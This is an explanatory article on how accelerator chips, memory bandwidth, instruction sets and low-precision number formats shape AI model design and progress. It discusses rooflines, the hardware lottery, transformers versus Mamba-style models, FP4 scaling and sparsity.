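# How hardware, instruction sets and system architecture limit progress toward advanced AI

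## What happens in the hardware when a large AI model is trained or used?

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Using the model means running the same procedure with the weights fixed. Both require so much arithmetic that an ordinary processor would take far too long, so AI companies use accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The design of these chips, and of the software and networks around them, lets some computations run more efficiently than others. Researchers disagree about how much this now holds AI back, and about whether better algorithms can work around it or the hardware has to change too.

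### The computing stack

The computing stack consists of several layers between the physics of a chip and a working model, and a single multiplication passes through all of them. For example, one step in a language model might multiply the input, 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each represented by a row of 8,000 numbers, by a weight matrix of 8,000 by 32,000 numbers. Each number in the result is the sum of the products of the entries in one input row and the matching entries in one column of the weight matrix.

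The researcher who designs the model sets those sizes and writes the step as one line of Python, such as `y = x @ w`. A framework, a software library such as PyTorch or JAX, turns the line into an operation for the accelerator. A compiler or a library of ready-made code then supplies a kernel, a small program that performs the operation on the accelerator. Compilers often merge neighbouring operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to go to memory and back. The kernel cuts both matrices into tiles that fit in the fast memory on the chip. It therefore loads parts of each matrix more than once, and tile size affects how much data has to move, as *All About Rooflines* explains in How To Scale Your Model, a 2025 online textbook by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

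The instruction set, the list of commands a chip accepts, sits below the kernel and is the boundary between software and hardware. The commands here are ones like "fetch this tile" or "multiply these two blocks and add the product to the running total". On an accelerator, one such command can set off thousands of multiplications in a matrix unit, a circuit built only for this work, which Nvidia calls a tensor core. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 896 tensor cores spread over 224 processing blocks, according to Tom's Hardware, and 336 billion transistors, the switches that make up every circuit, according to Wccftech. A TPU has fewer, larger parts. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a core for matrix multiplication, with a vector unit and some on-chip memory, attached to a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Data-centre GPUs also use HBM, which sits beside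 the chip and holds the weights and working data. At two bytes per number, the weight matrix in the example takes up 512 megabytes of HBM.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across several chips, which exchange partial results over links called the interconnect. A programmer who writes `y = x @ w` can ignore nearly all of this, because each layer of the system has a simplified description, called an abstraction, that hides the layers below it.

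### Training, prefill and decode

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes every token separately.

In training, the model predicts each next token in existing text. Because the text already contains the right answers, the hardware can work on all positions at once. This forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then computes how each weight should change, which takes about four more. Adding these gives the rule of thumb in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* that training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives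 a total of about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Using the trained model has two phases. During prefill, the hardware processes the whole input in parallel, much as in training but without the backward pass. During decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and each step must wait for the previous one because each new token becomes part of the next step's input. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the system stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values") and rereads them for each new token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, attribute most of the difficulty of serving language models to decode. Decode does not resemble training, yet companies have long served models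 on scaled-down versions of training systems.

All of this is mostly matrix multiplication because the transformer is. *How To Scale Your Model* counts three matrix multiplications in a feed-forward step and four in an attention step, plus two more that compare tokens with one another and combine the results. Everything else adds little arithmetic. The arithmetic for the comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, but in training it dominates only once the text is longer than about eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a model 8,000 numbers wide. Matrix multiplication also takes most of the measured time, though a smaller share than it does of the arithmetic. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's H200 GPU it took 57 to 75 percent of the time in a prefill step and 65 to 72 percent in a decode step.

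Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about 2N³ operations on 2N² numbers, so doubling N requires eight times the arithmetic on only four times the data. Few operations have this property. According to the same textbook, it is a large part of why AI developers use designs dominated by matrix multiplication, because such designs get easier to run efficiently as they grow.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

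An accelerator has a peak arithmetic rate, in FLOP per second, and a memory bandwidth, in bytes per second. Which of them limits a given computation depends on its arithmetic intensity: the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson put the relation into a formula in 2009, the roofline model:

attainable rate = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × intensity)

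On a graph with intensity along the bottom, the attainable rate climbs in a straight line and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof. A computation to the left of the bend is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not help it, while one to the right is compute-bound. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* plots programs for TPUs and GPUs against this line. The bend is in a different place for each chip, so an operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another, as *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes. The bend is at close to 300 operations per byte for Nvidia's H100 and about 206 for the H200, which has the same peak rate but faster memory. An operation with an intensity of 250 is therefore memory-bound on the H100 and compute-bound on the H200.

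Nvidia rates a board of eight B200s, a widely used chip of the generation before Rubin, at 36 PFLOP/s (36 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) in BF16, a two-byte number format. That figure assumes that half the weights are zeros the chip can skip. For ordinary dense matrices the rate is half as high, or 2.25 PFLOP/s per chip. The board's memory bandwidth is 64 terabytes per second, or 8 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the same per-chip figures for dense arithmetic and bandwidth. Dividing the arithmetic rate by the bandwidth shows that a B200 has to perform about 281 operations on every byte it fetches to use its full arithmetic capacity.

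The multiplication described earlier passes this test easily. With 1,000 tokens, it takes 512 billion operations and moves 592 megabytes of weights, inputs and results, an intensity of about 865 operations per byte. The arithmetic takes 0.23 milliseconds and the data transfer 0.07 milliseconds, and since the two can overlap, the matrix units stay busy. During decode for a single user, the same step processes one token instead of 1,000. The arithmetic then takes only 0.23 microseconds, but reading the weights still takes 64 microseconds. The intensity falls to one operation per byte, because each two-byte weight takes part in only one multiplication and one addition.

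Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each, which just fits in a B200's memory. The GPU has to read all the weights to generate each token, which takes 17.5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.06 milliseconds.

The usual remedy is batching, in which the system decodes for many users together and uses each weight for all of them while it is on the chip. With large matrices, a BF16 multiplication performs roughly as many operations per byte as there are tokens in the batch, so the B200 needs about 281 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* warns that batches this large are hard to assemble without making everyone wait. Batching also doesn't make reading the KV cache more efficient, because each user has a separate cache. In a standard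 transformer, the chip performs about one operation for each byte of cache it reads, whatever the batch size.

| Chip and number format | Peak rate, dense (PFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte to stay busy | Tokens per batch to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, BF16 (2 bytes) | 2.25 | 8 | 281 | 281 |
| B200, FP8 (1 byte) | 4.5 | 8 | 563 | 281 |
| Rubin, BF16 (2 bytes) | 4 | 19.2 | 208 | 208 |
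| Rubin, FP8 (1 byte) | 17.5 | 19.2 | 911 | 456 |

The last column counts only the traffic from weights. The bandwidth for Rubin is Nvidia's figure for the GPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Nvidia lists a preliminary 22 terabytes per second for eight-GPU boards, a target that memory suppliers were having trouble meeting, according to SemiAnalysis.

Arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth from one hardware generation to the next, an imbalance engineers call the memory wall. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The change from B200 to Rubin depends on the number format, since the newer chip is easier to keep fully used in BF16 but much harder in FP8. Energy use adds to the problem. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip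 memory, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip, though these figures come from an old manufacturing process.

Real programs can run well below the speed the roofline allows. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed one-user decode for models of seven to eight billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs. On the L4, a modest chip with 300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, Qwen-2.5-7B ran at 81 percent of the speed that bandwidth alone would allow. On the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, it ran at 27 percent, taking 14.83 milliseconds per token instead of 3.93. Chen attributes the gap to the time the host processor spends launching many small kernels. As a test, Chen recorded the sequence of kernels once and replayed it without separate launches. The H100 became 1.26 times faster and the L4 hardly changed, which is consistent with this explanation.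 But the H100 still took 11.78 milliseconds per token, so launches account for only about 3 of the 11 lost milliseconds. Messages between chips also take a minimum amount of time, however small they are. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives the example of a common operation that adds up results across the GPUs of an H100 server, which takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte.

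Utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real workload achieves, reflects all these losses. The usual version is model FLOPs utilization, which Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* traces to the company's paper on its PaLM language model. It counts only the operations that the model requires, so redundant work does not improve the score. Chips do not reach 100 percent in practice. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that H100s and B200s usually reach 80 or 85 percent of their advertised peak, and TPUs about 95 percent. A low score does not prove that a chip is being run badly, because some workloads are limited by memory. A B200 decoding for one user, for example, cannot exceed 0.4 percent even at full memory bandwidth.

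### What "software alone" can mean

Better software gets more out of a given chip. Whether software alone can lead to advanced AI is a separate question, and the idea that it can covers several different claims. The field has no agreed definition of advanced AI. Here it means systems that match the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work, including AI research.

The scaling claim is that more chips of today's design, running better algorithms, are enough to reach advanced AI. Chips may become cheaper and more numerous, but engineers don't have to rethink what the chips are good at. The co-design claim is that this is not enough, and that engineers must choose models, software and hardware together, step by step, fitting each to the limits of the others. For example, they might adopt a new number format or change the balance of memory and arithmetic. The new-computer claim is that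 digital chips with separate memory and arithmetic cannot support advanced AI at all. Proposed successors include analog circuits that compute inside the memory, photonic chips that compute with light, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way neurons fire.

Much of the hardware literature favours co-design, meaning that hardware and software are designed together. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, observe that peak arithmetic speed is rarely the limit by itself, and that the most capable systems in practice come from co-design. Patel and Singh also tie future progress to co-design, and judge neuromorphic and photonic chips not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B shows how a model can suit one kind of chip better than another. It splits its attention step into pieces 64 numbers wide,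 which is standard on GPUs but a poor match for the larger matrix units of TPUs, according to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* (Google rents out TPUs, so it has an interest in the point). Chip makers are also adapting. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for running language models. Nvidia now sells a separate accelerator for that job, the Groq 3 LPX, alongside its GPUs.

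These examples show that co-design helps. The co-design claim, that it is necessary, is harder to establish because a mismatch between model and chip seldom makes a computation impossible. With enough memory, today's accelerators can in principle carry out any computation a model requires, however badly it suits them. A mismatch means that the computation takes more time, money and electricity. For example, a model that reasons through 20,000 tokens before answering needs almost six minutes at 17.5 milliseconds per token. Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve that time without changing the answer.

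High costs can still limit capability when the budget or time is fixed. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 B200s could repeat the training of Llama 3 70B in about 81 days. At 20 percent, the developer must wait twice as long, pay for twice as many chips, or settle for half the training text and a weaker model. The same problem arises when reasoning models are used, because they get better answers by generating more tokens, and slow decoding makes each token more expensive. Some tasks also have deadlines. If a robot needs a new token every 10 milliseconds, Chen's H100 is too slow, since it takes 11.78 milliseconds even after the fix.

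## Has the available hardware decided which AI ideas succeeded?

Running a model on a chip that suits it poorly takes extra time and money, so researchers may give up on an idea before anyone finds out how good it is. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this problem its name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

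### Hooker's argument

Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a machine that could run any program. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough. A century later, engineers had to rediscover ideas such as the stored program and conditional branching.

Neural networks are the main example. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation, a method for calculating how each weight in a network should change, and had used it to train convolutional networks, which detect patterns in small patches of an image. But ordinary processors fetched data through a single channel to memory and did little in parallel, so the matrix multiplications in a deep network took far too long. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s, but most were for logic programming, and the few neural-network chips had too small a market to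 survive. Symbolic AI, which encodes knowledge as rules, suited the existing computers and programming languages well, and most AI researchers worked on it.

In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics and video games. Deep networks made large gains in image recognition from 2011 on. Hooker compares two projects to show how much the hardware mattered. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

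Hooker expects specialized chips to make the problem worse. In 2019 a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on operations with a proven market, above all matrix multiplication. Each new chip then speeds up mainstream models more than unusual ones, so unusual ideas fall further behind. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs poorly on GPUs. Hooker does not claim that deep networks are the wrong approach, and concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other hardware.

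### Why transformers suit GPUs better than recurrent networks

Before the transformer, the best language and translation models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far:

new state = f(W × old state + U × current token)

W and U are weight matrices, and f is a nonlinear function. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a chip can prepare all the tokens at once, but it has to compute the states one by one, because each depends on the one before. Training on a text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row.

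These steps also use a GPU inefficiently. At each step, W multiplies only one row of numbers per text, so the GPU does about one operation per byte, as in decode for a single user. To keep a B200 busy, a developer must train on about 281 texts at once, and memory limits how many fit. A transformer has no state to wait for, so it can process 1,000 rows at once from a single text of 1,000 tokens.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and gave parallel computation as a main reason for using it. For a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, a recurrent layer takes on the order of n × d² operations in n consecutive steps. An attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations, but the number of consecutive steps doesn't grow with the length of the text. Attention therefore needs less arithmetic when n is smaller than d, and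 more when n is larger. It also connects any two tokens directly, while in a recurrent network information from the first token has to pass through every later state to reach the last. Shorter paths make it easier for a model to learn connections between distant words, whatever hardware it runs on.

GPUs did influence the details of the Transformer's design. The model compares two tokens using a dot product, which multiplies their vectors' matching numbers and adds up the results. The main alternative was a small neural network, which takes a similar amount of arithmetic in theory. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products because matrix multiplication code made them much faster in practice. They also noted that a more sophisticated comparison might improve the model.

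Vaswani and colleagues' large transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on English-to-German translation, against 24.6 for Google's recurrent system. Each took an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. But Vaswani and colleagues estimated the operations from training time and the speed of the GPUs, so the figure for a recurrent model includes operations that an underused GPU could have done but didn't. The comparison shows that the transformer was better on the GPUs of 2017, but not how much of its advantage came from using them more fully.

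A design can suit the available hardware in two ways. It can be parallel, which helps on any fast machine, because a chain of 1,000 dependent steps must run one step at a time on every computer. It can also consist of matrix multiplication, which helps on today's accelerators in particular. The H100's matrix units perform 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, while its ordinary arithmetic units perform 67 trillion in a four-byte format, according to *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*, a post on Tri Dao's website. Transformers have both advantages, while Mamba, which Dao and Albert Gu introduced in 2023, had only the first.

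### From Mamba to Mamba-2

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network without the nonlinear function f between steps. Its core can be written for a single input number x at each token:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here h is the state, a controls how much of the old state the model keeps, B controls what it writes and C controls what it reads out. The model computes a, B and C from the current token, so what it keeps and writes depends on that token. Because every step is linear, two consecutive steps are equivalent to one step of the same form, which multiplies the old state by a₂a₁ and adds a₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂. The chip can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 tokens. This procedure, called a scan, is highly parallel, but it does not use the matrix units.

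Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, found a way around this. In Mamba, every number in the state has its own a. They made all of them share one, which slightly reduces what the model can express. Written out for the third token, the output then becomes:

y₃ = (C₃·B₃)x₃ + a₃(C₃·B₂)x₂ + a₃a₂(C₃·B₁)x₁

This is close to attention, because it compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up the inputs, weighted by the results. The a terms reduce the weight of older tokens. A single matrix multiplication therefore produces the outputs for the whole text, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

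To avoid this, Mamba-2 cuts the text into chunks. It treats each chunk as if it began with an empty state, and uses matrix multiplication to compute the chunk's outputs and ending state. A short scan then passes the states from chunk to chunk, and a last multiplication adds the effect of the earlier text to each output. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, and the total grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

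Dao and Gu found that this method ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimized attention kernel, at sequence lengths of about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000. A complete Mamba-2 model can still train more slowly than a transformer on short texts, because half of a transformer's layers are feed-forward layers, which are very efficient on GPUs.

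| Design | Consecutive steps to train on n tokens, per layer | Uses matrix units well in training | Memory of earlier text during decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic recurrent network | n | Only with many texts at once | Fixed size |
| Transformer | Constant | Yes | Grows with the text |
| Mamba | About log n | No | Fixed size |
| Mamba-2 | About log n | Yes | Fixed size |

Fitting Mamba-2 to training hardware made it less efficient at inference. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Dao and Gu, reports that Mamba-2 performs worse than the original Mamba when both use equal resources for inference. Its decode step also performs only about 2.5 operations per byte moved, which leaves most of the chip idle. Mamba-3 replaces part of this step with a small matrix multiplication and does up to four times as much arithmetic per token, which improves the model. The step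 still takes about the same time because its speed is limited by memory transfers.

### Hybrids and linear attention in 2026

State-space models can't hold every detail of a long text because their state has a fixed size. Dao and Gu found that adding a few attention layers fixes much of this problem. With 2.7 billion weights, a pure transformer and a pure Mamba-2 both averaged 60.2 percent on a set of language tests, while a Mamba-2 with six attention layers out of 64 averaged 61.0. Dao and Gu suggest that the attention layers look up earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to compress everything into its state. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) refines this explanation. In the hybrids it examines, the attention layers look up the tokens, but the other layers help determine what they look for.

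Many of these other layers now use linear attention. Standard attention passes its comparison scores through softmax, a function that turns them into weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves softmax out, so the chip can build a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. A widely used version, Gated DeltaNet, also erases what the summary holds under a given key before writing something new there. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent models from the Qwen team that use Gated DeltaNet, and models from Kimi, Z.ai, Upstage and inclusionAI that use a close relative, Kimi Delta Attention.

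According to Lahoti and colleagues, large hybrids match pure transformers and are much more efficient. The evidence for models without any standard attention comes from smaller scales. At 1.5 billion weights, Mamba-3 beat a transformer by 2.2 percentage points. Siems and colleagues also report better results than a transformer at 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. The transformer's position is therefore less secure than in 2020, though the newer models caught up partly by taking a form that GPUs run well.

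### Does the Bitter Lesson contradict the hardware lottery?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a different account of why some ideas succeed. He argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but progress levels off and general methods that use more computation eventually overtake this approach. Most chess researchers had relied on human understanding of the game, but the program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Search combined with learning succeeded in Go 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning can use almost any amount of it.

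The two arguments mostly answer different questions. Sutton compares general methods with methods that rely on human knowledge, while Hooker asks which methods the available machines can run cheaply. Neural networks fit both accounts, since they won in the end, as Sutton would predict, but only after decades without suitable hardware. The Bitter Lesson also can't choose between a transformer and Mamba, because both are general learning methods. (Whether language models are a pure example of the lesson is itself uncertain. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes Sutton's remark from 2025 that they use massive computation but also take in a lot of human knowledge.)

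The arguments do differ over what "computation" means. Sutton treats it as one resource with a falling price, but on an H100 an operation inside a matrix multiplication is about 15 times cheaper than one outside it. If two methods are equally general, the one built from matrix multiplications can therefore use far more computation for the same money. Even Sutton's chess example depended on special hardware.

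Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind discuss two readings of deep learning's success on the blog Computer Architecture Today. In the first, deep learning succeeded on its merits because it kept improving as developers gave it more computation, and sharing one type of hardware lets everyone progress faster. In the second, success leads to more specialized chips, which bring more success to the same methods, and nobody notices what the field is missing. They note that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence reduces to matrix multiplication, and they recommend making accelerators more general. Mamba-2 weakens their worry a little, because a model that did not seem to suit the hardware turned out to need only a small change.

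### Has a better idea been lost?

Nobody can rerun history with different chips, but if a better idea lost because of hardware, there should be some evidence. The idea should outperform the one that won when both get the same data, the same amount of arithmetic and similar engineering effort, and its advantage should last as models grow. Its practical disadvantage should come from the design of particular chips, not from steps that must run one after another. Researchers can check much of this on today's accelerators, because a model poorly suited to them still runs. But the test can miss ideas that only work at large scale, as it probably would have missed neural networks in 1989.

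Giving each design equal engineering effort is also hard. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV* points out that Transformers had benefited from seven years of systems optimization when Mamba-2 appeared. Engineers writing for PyTorch later made Mamba-2's core 1.5 to 2.5 times faster on the same GPUs by merging its five kernels into one. An early speed test can therefore make a new design look worse than it is.

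None of the cases above meets the whole standard. Neural networks come closest, because essentially the same methods struggled on one kind of hardware and succeeded on another. But they were only delayed, and Google's use of 16,000 processor cores suggests that cheaper ordinary processors would eventually have made them practical too. Babbage's engine was also delayed, and no rival design beat it by being better suited to the workshops of 1837. Classic recurrent networks don't meet the standard because each step has to wait for the previous one, which would slow them down on any hardware.

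Mamba's disadvantage came from the chips, but the loss seems to have been small. On Dao and Gu's language tests, Mamba-2 scored 60.2 percent, slightly above the 59.9 percent of a similarly sized Mamba, despite its simpler state. Researchers have also started to restore expressive power in forms that GPUs run well. Siems and colleagues widened the range of two quantities in Kimi Delta Attention, which lets a single layer track four objects as they change places, and the model kept 96 to 97 percent of its speed. But it did about as well as the original at language modelling, so the lack of this ability had not been limiting the original on that task at that size.

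*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) makes the stronger claim that GPUs made the transformer the easy choice and the field mistook that ease for a discovery about intelligence. Seol points out that brain regions differ in structure, and that convolutional networks learned to recognize images from less data than later designs. But the differences between brain regions don't show that a rival AI design would do better with the same resources. Convolutional networks also run very well on GPUs, so the hardware can't easily explain why transformers replaced them.

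Unstructured pruning, a way of saving computation rather than a rival kind of model, is a more convincing example of hardware bias. It removes individual weights wherever a network can do without them. Hooker noted in 2020 that it compressed networks very successfully but did not suit the chips and kernels of the time, and predicted that hardware would adapt. The matrix units in Nvidia's A100, released that year, could skip zeros, but only if every group of four weights contained two of them.

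## How do instruction sets and number formats limit what a chip can do for AI?

The A100 GPU can skip zeros in only one pattern because its instruction set has an instruction for that pattern but none for zeros in random places. Programmers can still build almost any computation from simpler instructions, but each operation then takes more time and energy. The increase depends largely on how much work one instruction does and how many bits each number uses.

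### The energy cost of an instruction

To multiply two numbers, a processor has to fetch the instruction, decode it into signals for its circuits, and read the numbers from its registers, which are small, fast stores next to the arithmetic units. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the energy for these steps at about 30 picojoules on a GPU, using figures for an old manufacturing process. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the product to a third takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Ordinary processors use much more energy on overhead, because they also predict which instructions will come next and reorder them. Dally cites 250 picojoules per instruction for one ARM processor, while adding two 16-bit integers takes about 0.03.

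Nvidia reduced the overhead by making each instruction do more. In 2015 it added an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and sums the products, and in 2017 one that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four-number dot product | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
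| 4-by-4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

The arithmetic uses about the same energy per operation in all three rows, so all the savings come from spreading the overhead over more operations. For the matrix instruction, the overhead is 27 percent of the arithmetic energy, according to course slides from Stanford (2024). Dally lists 22 percent, which is roughly the overhead's share of the total. In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the overhead of Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11 percent. Making instructions larger still can therefore save little more energy.

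Only computations that fit the large instructions get this saving. By Dally's figures, an operation outside a matrix multiplication uses about 14 times as much energy as one inside it, similar to the 15-fold gap in speed on the H100.

### GPU threads and systolic arrays

GPUs and TPUs organize this work differently. A GPU programmer writes a program for one thread, and the hardware runs 32 copies of it together, each on different data. When one group of 32 waits for memory, the chip switches to another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026) that this approach is much easier to program than older ways of applying one instruction to many numbers.

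Matrix units fit this model awkwardly, because a block of a matrix doesn't belong to any single thread. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, one thread starts the multiplication of a whole block. The matrix unit then carries it out while other threads load data or do different arithmetic. Huang said Nvidia had recently added a way to write programs in terms of blocks, or tiles, to make the matrix units easier to use.

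The matrix unit of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each hold one weight. Inputs enter at one side and move one cell per clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. The finished sums come out at the bottom. The array reads each input from memory once and uses it in a whole row of cells, without fetching an instruction or reading a register between cells. Google has built arrays of 128 by 128 and 256 by 256 cells, and the larger can do 65,536 multiply-add operations per cycle.

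A TPU also relies on the compiler to schedule in advance what each unit will do in each cycle and to pack commands for several units into one long instruction, so the chip needs less control circuitry. This works well when the size of every matrix is known before the program runs, as it usually is for a neural network, but less well when the next step depends on the data. Narrow matrices also leave cells idle. For example, the attention heads in gpt-oss-120B are 64 numbers wide, so they can fill only a quarter of the rows in a 256-wide array.

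GPUs have come to resemble TPUs in computing larger blocks of results with each matrix instruction. One matrix instruction on Nvidia's 2017 chips produced a 4-by-4 block, while one on Blackwell produces a block of at least 128 by 128. Larger instructions also tie software more closely to one generation of chips. According to a post by PyTorch developers, Blackwell dropped the matrix instruction used by the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. FlashAttention-3, the best attention kernel for Hopper, therefore did not run on Blackwell.

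### Rounding to 16, 8 and 4 bits

Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less energy. As in long multiplication by hand, the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Dally lists 3.1 picojoules for multiplying two 32-bit integers and 0.2 for two 8-bit integers, close to the 16-fold difference expected when the length quadruples. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and bandwidth.

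A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, which gives it about the range of a 32-bit number with much less precision. The most common FP8 format has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

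FP4 needs scaling because it has so few values. The software divides a block of numbers by a shared scale so that the largest lands near 6, rounds the results to FP4 and stores the scale with them. MXFP4, an open industry format, uses one power-of-two scale for every 32 numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one FP8 scale for every 16 numbers, plus one scale for the whole matrix. MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5, including the block scales.

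Suppose a block's largest number is 9 and it also contains 3.2, 1.4 and −4.4. NVFP4 can use a scale of 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 gives 6, 2.13, 0.93 and −2.93, which round to 6, 2, 1 and −3. Multiplying these by 1.5 gives 9, 3, 1.5 and −4.5. The nearest scales available in MXFP4 are 1 and 2. A scale of 1 would cut the 9 down to 6, so MXFP4 uses 2, which leaves larger errors.

| Original | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
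|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 3.2 | 3.203 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1.398 | 1.375 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −4.4 | −4.406 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4 |

Small blocks help because a large number reduces the precision of the other numbers that share its scale. If the 9 were a 90, the NVFP4 scale would be 15, and 3.2 and 1.4 would round to zero. The matrix units keep running totals in 32 bits because adding a small product to an FP4 total would often leave it unchanged.

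*Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pretraining comparison in which MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so the MXFP4 run would have to process tokens 36 percent faster to finish in the same time. Huang and colleagues work at Nvidia, which designed NVFP4. The figure comes from a single comparison, so the penalty may differ for other models and training methods.

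NVFP4 reportedly made pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B about 1.9 times faster than FP8, the format already used for much of DeepSeek-V3's training. Running a finished model in NVFP4 seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Converting DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to NVFP4 lowered its score from 85 to 84 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and from 81 to 80 on the science test GPQA, but raised it from 89 to 91 on a mathematics test.

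### Why random zeros save so little

A chip can skip the multiplication when a weight is zero. The A100 does this with a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, storing only two weights from each group of four, along with two bits for the position of each. When the four corresponding inputs arrive, a selector picks the two that match the stored weights, and the matrix unit does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same time, so no part of the unit has to wait for another. In BF16, each group of weights also shrinks from 64 bits to 36, including the position bits.

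Random zeros don't have this regularity. If 90 percent of the weights are zero in random places, the chance that a 16-by-16 block contains only zeros is about two in a trillion, so a matrix unit can almost never skip a whole block. A programmer could instead process the remaining weights with ordinary instructions. That leaves a tenth of the operations, but by Dally's figures each uses 14 times as much energy, so the total is higher than if the matrix unit had multiplied all the zeros too. The chip also has to look up where each weight belongs and collect inputs from scattered places in memory. In the 2026 lecture, Dally said he and Song Han had shown around 2015 that most connections in a network can be removed without loss of accuracy. He said he then spent four or five years trying to make this work well in hardware.

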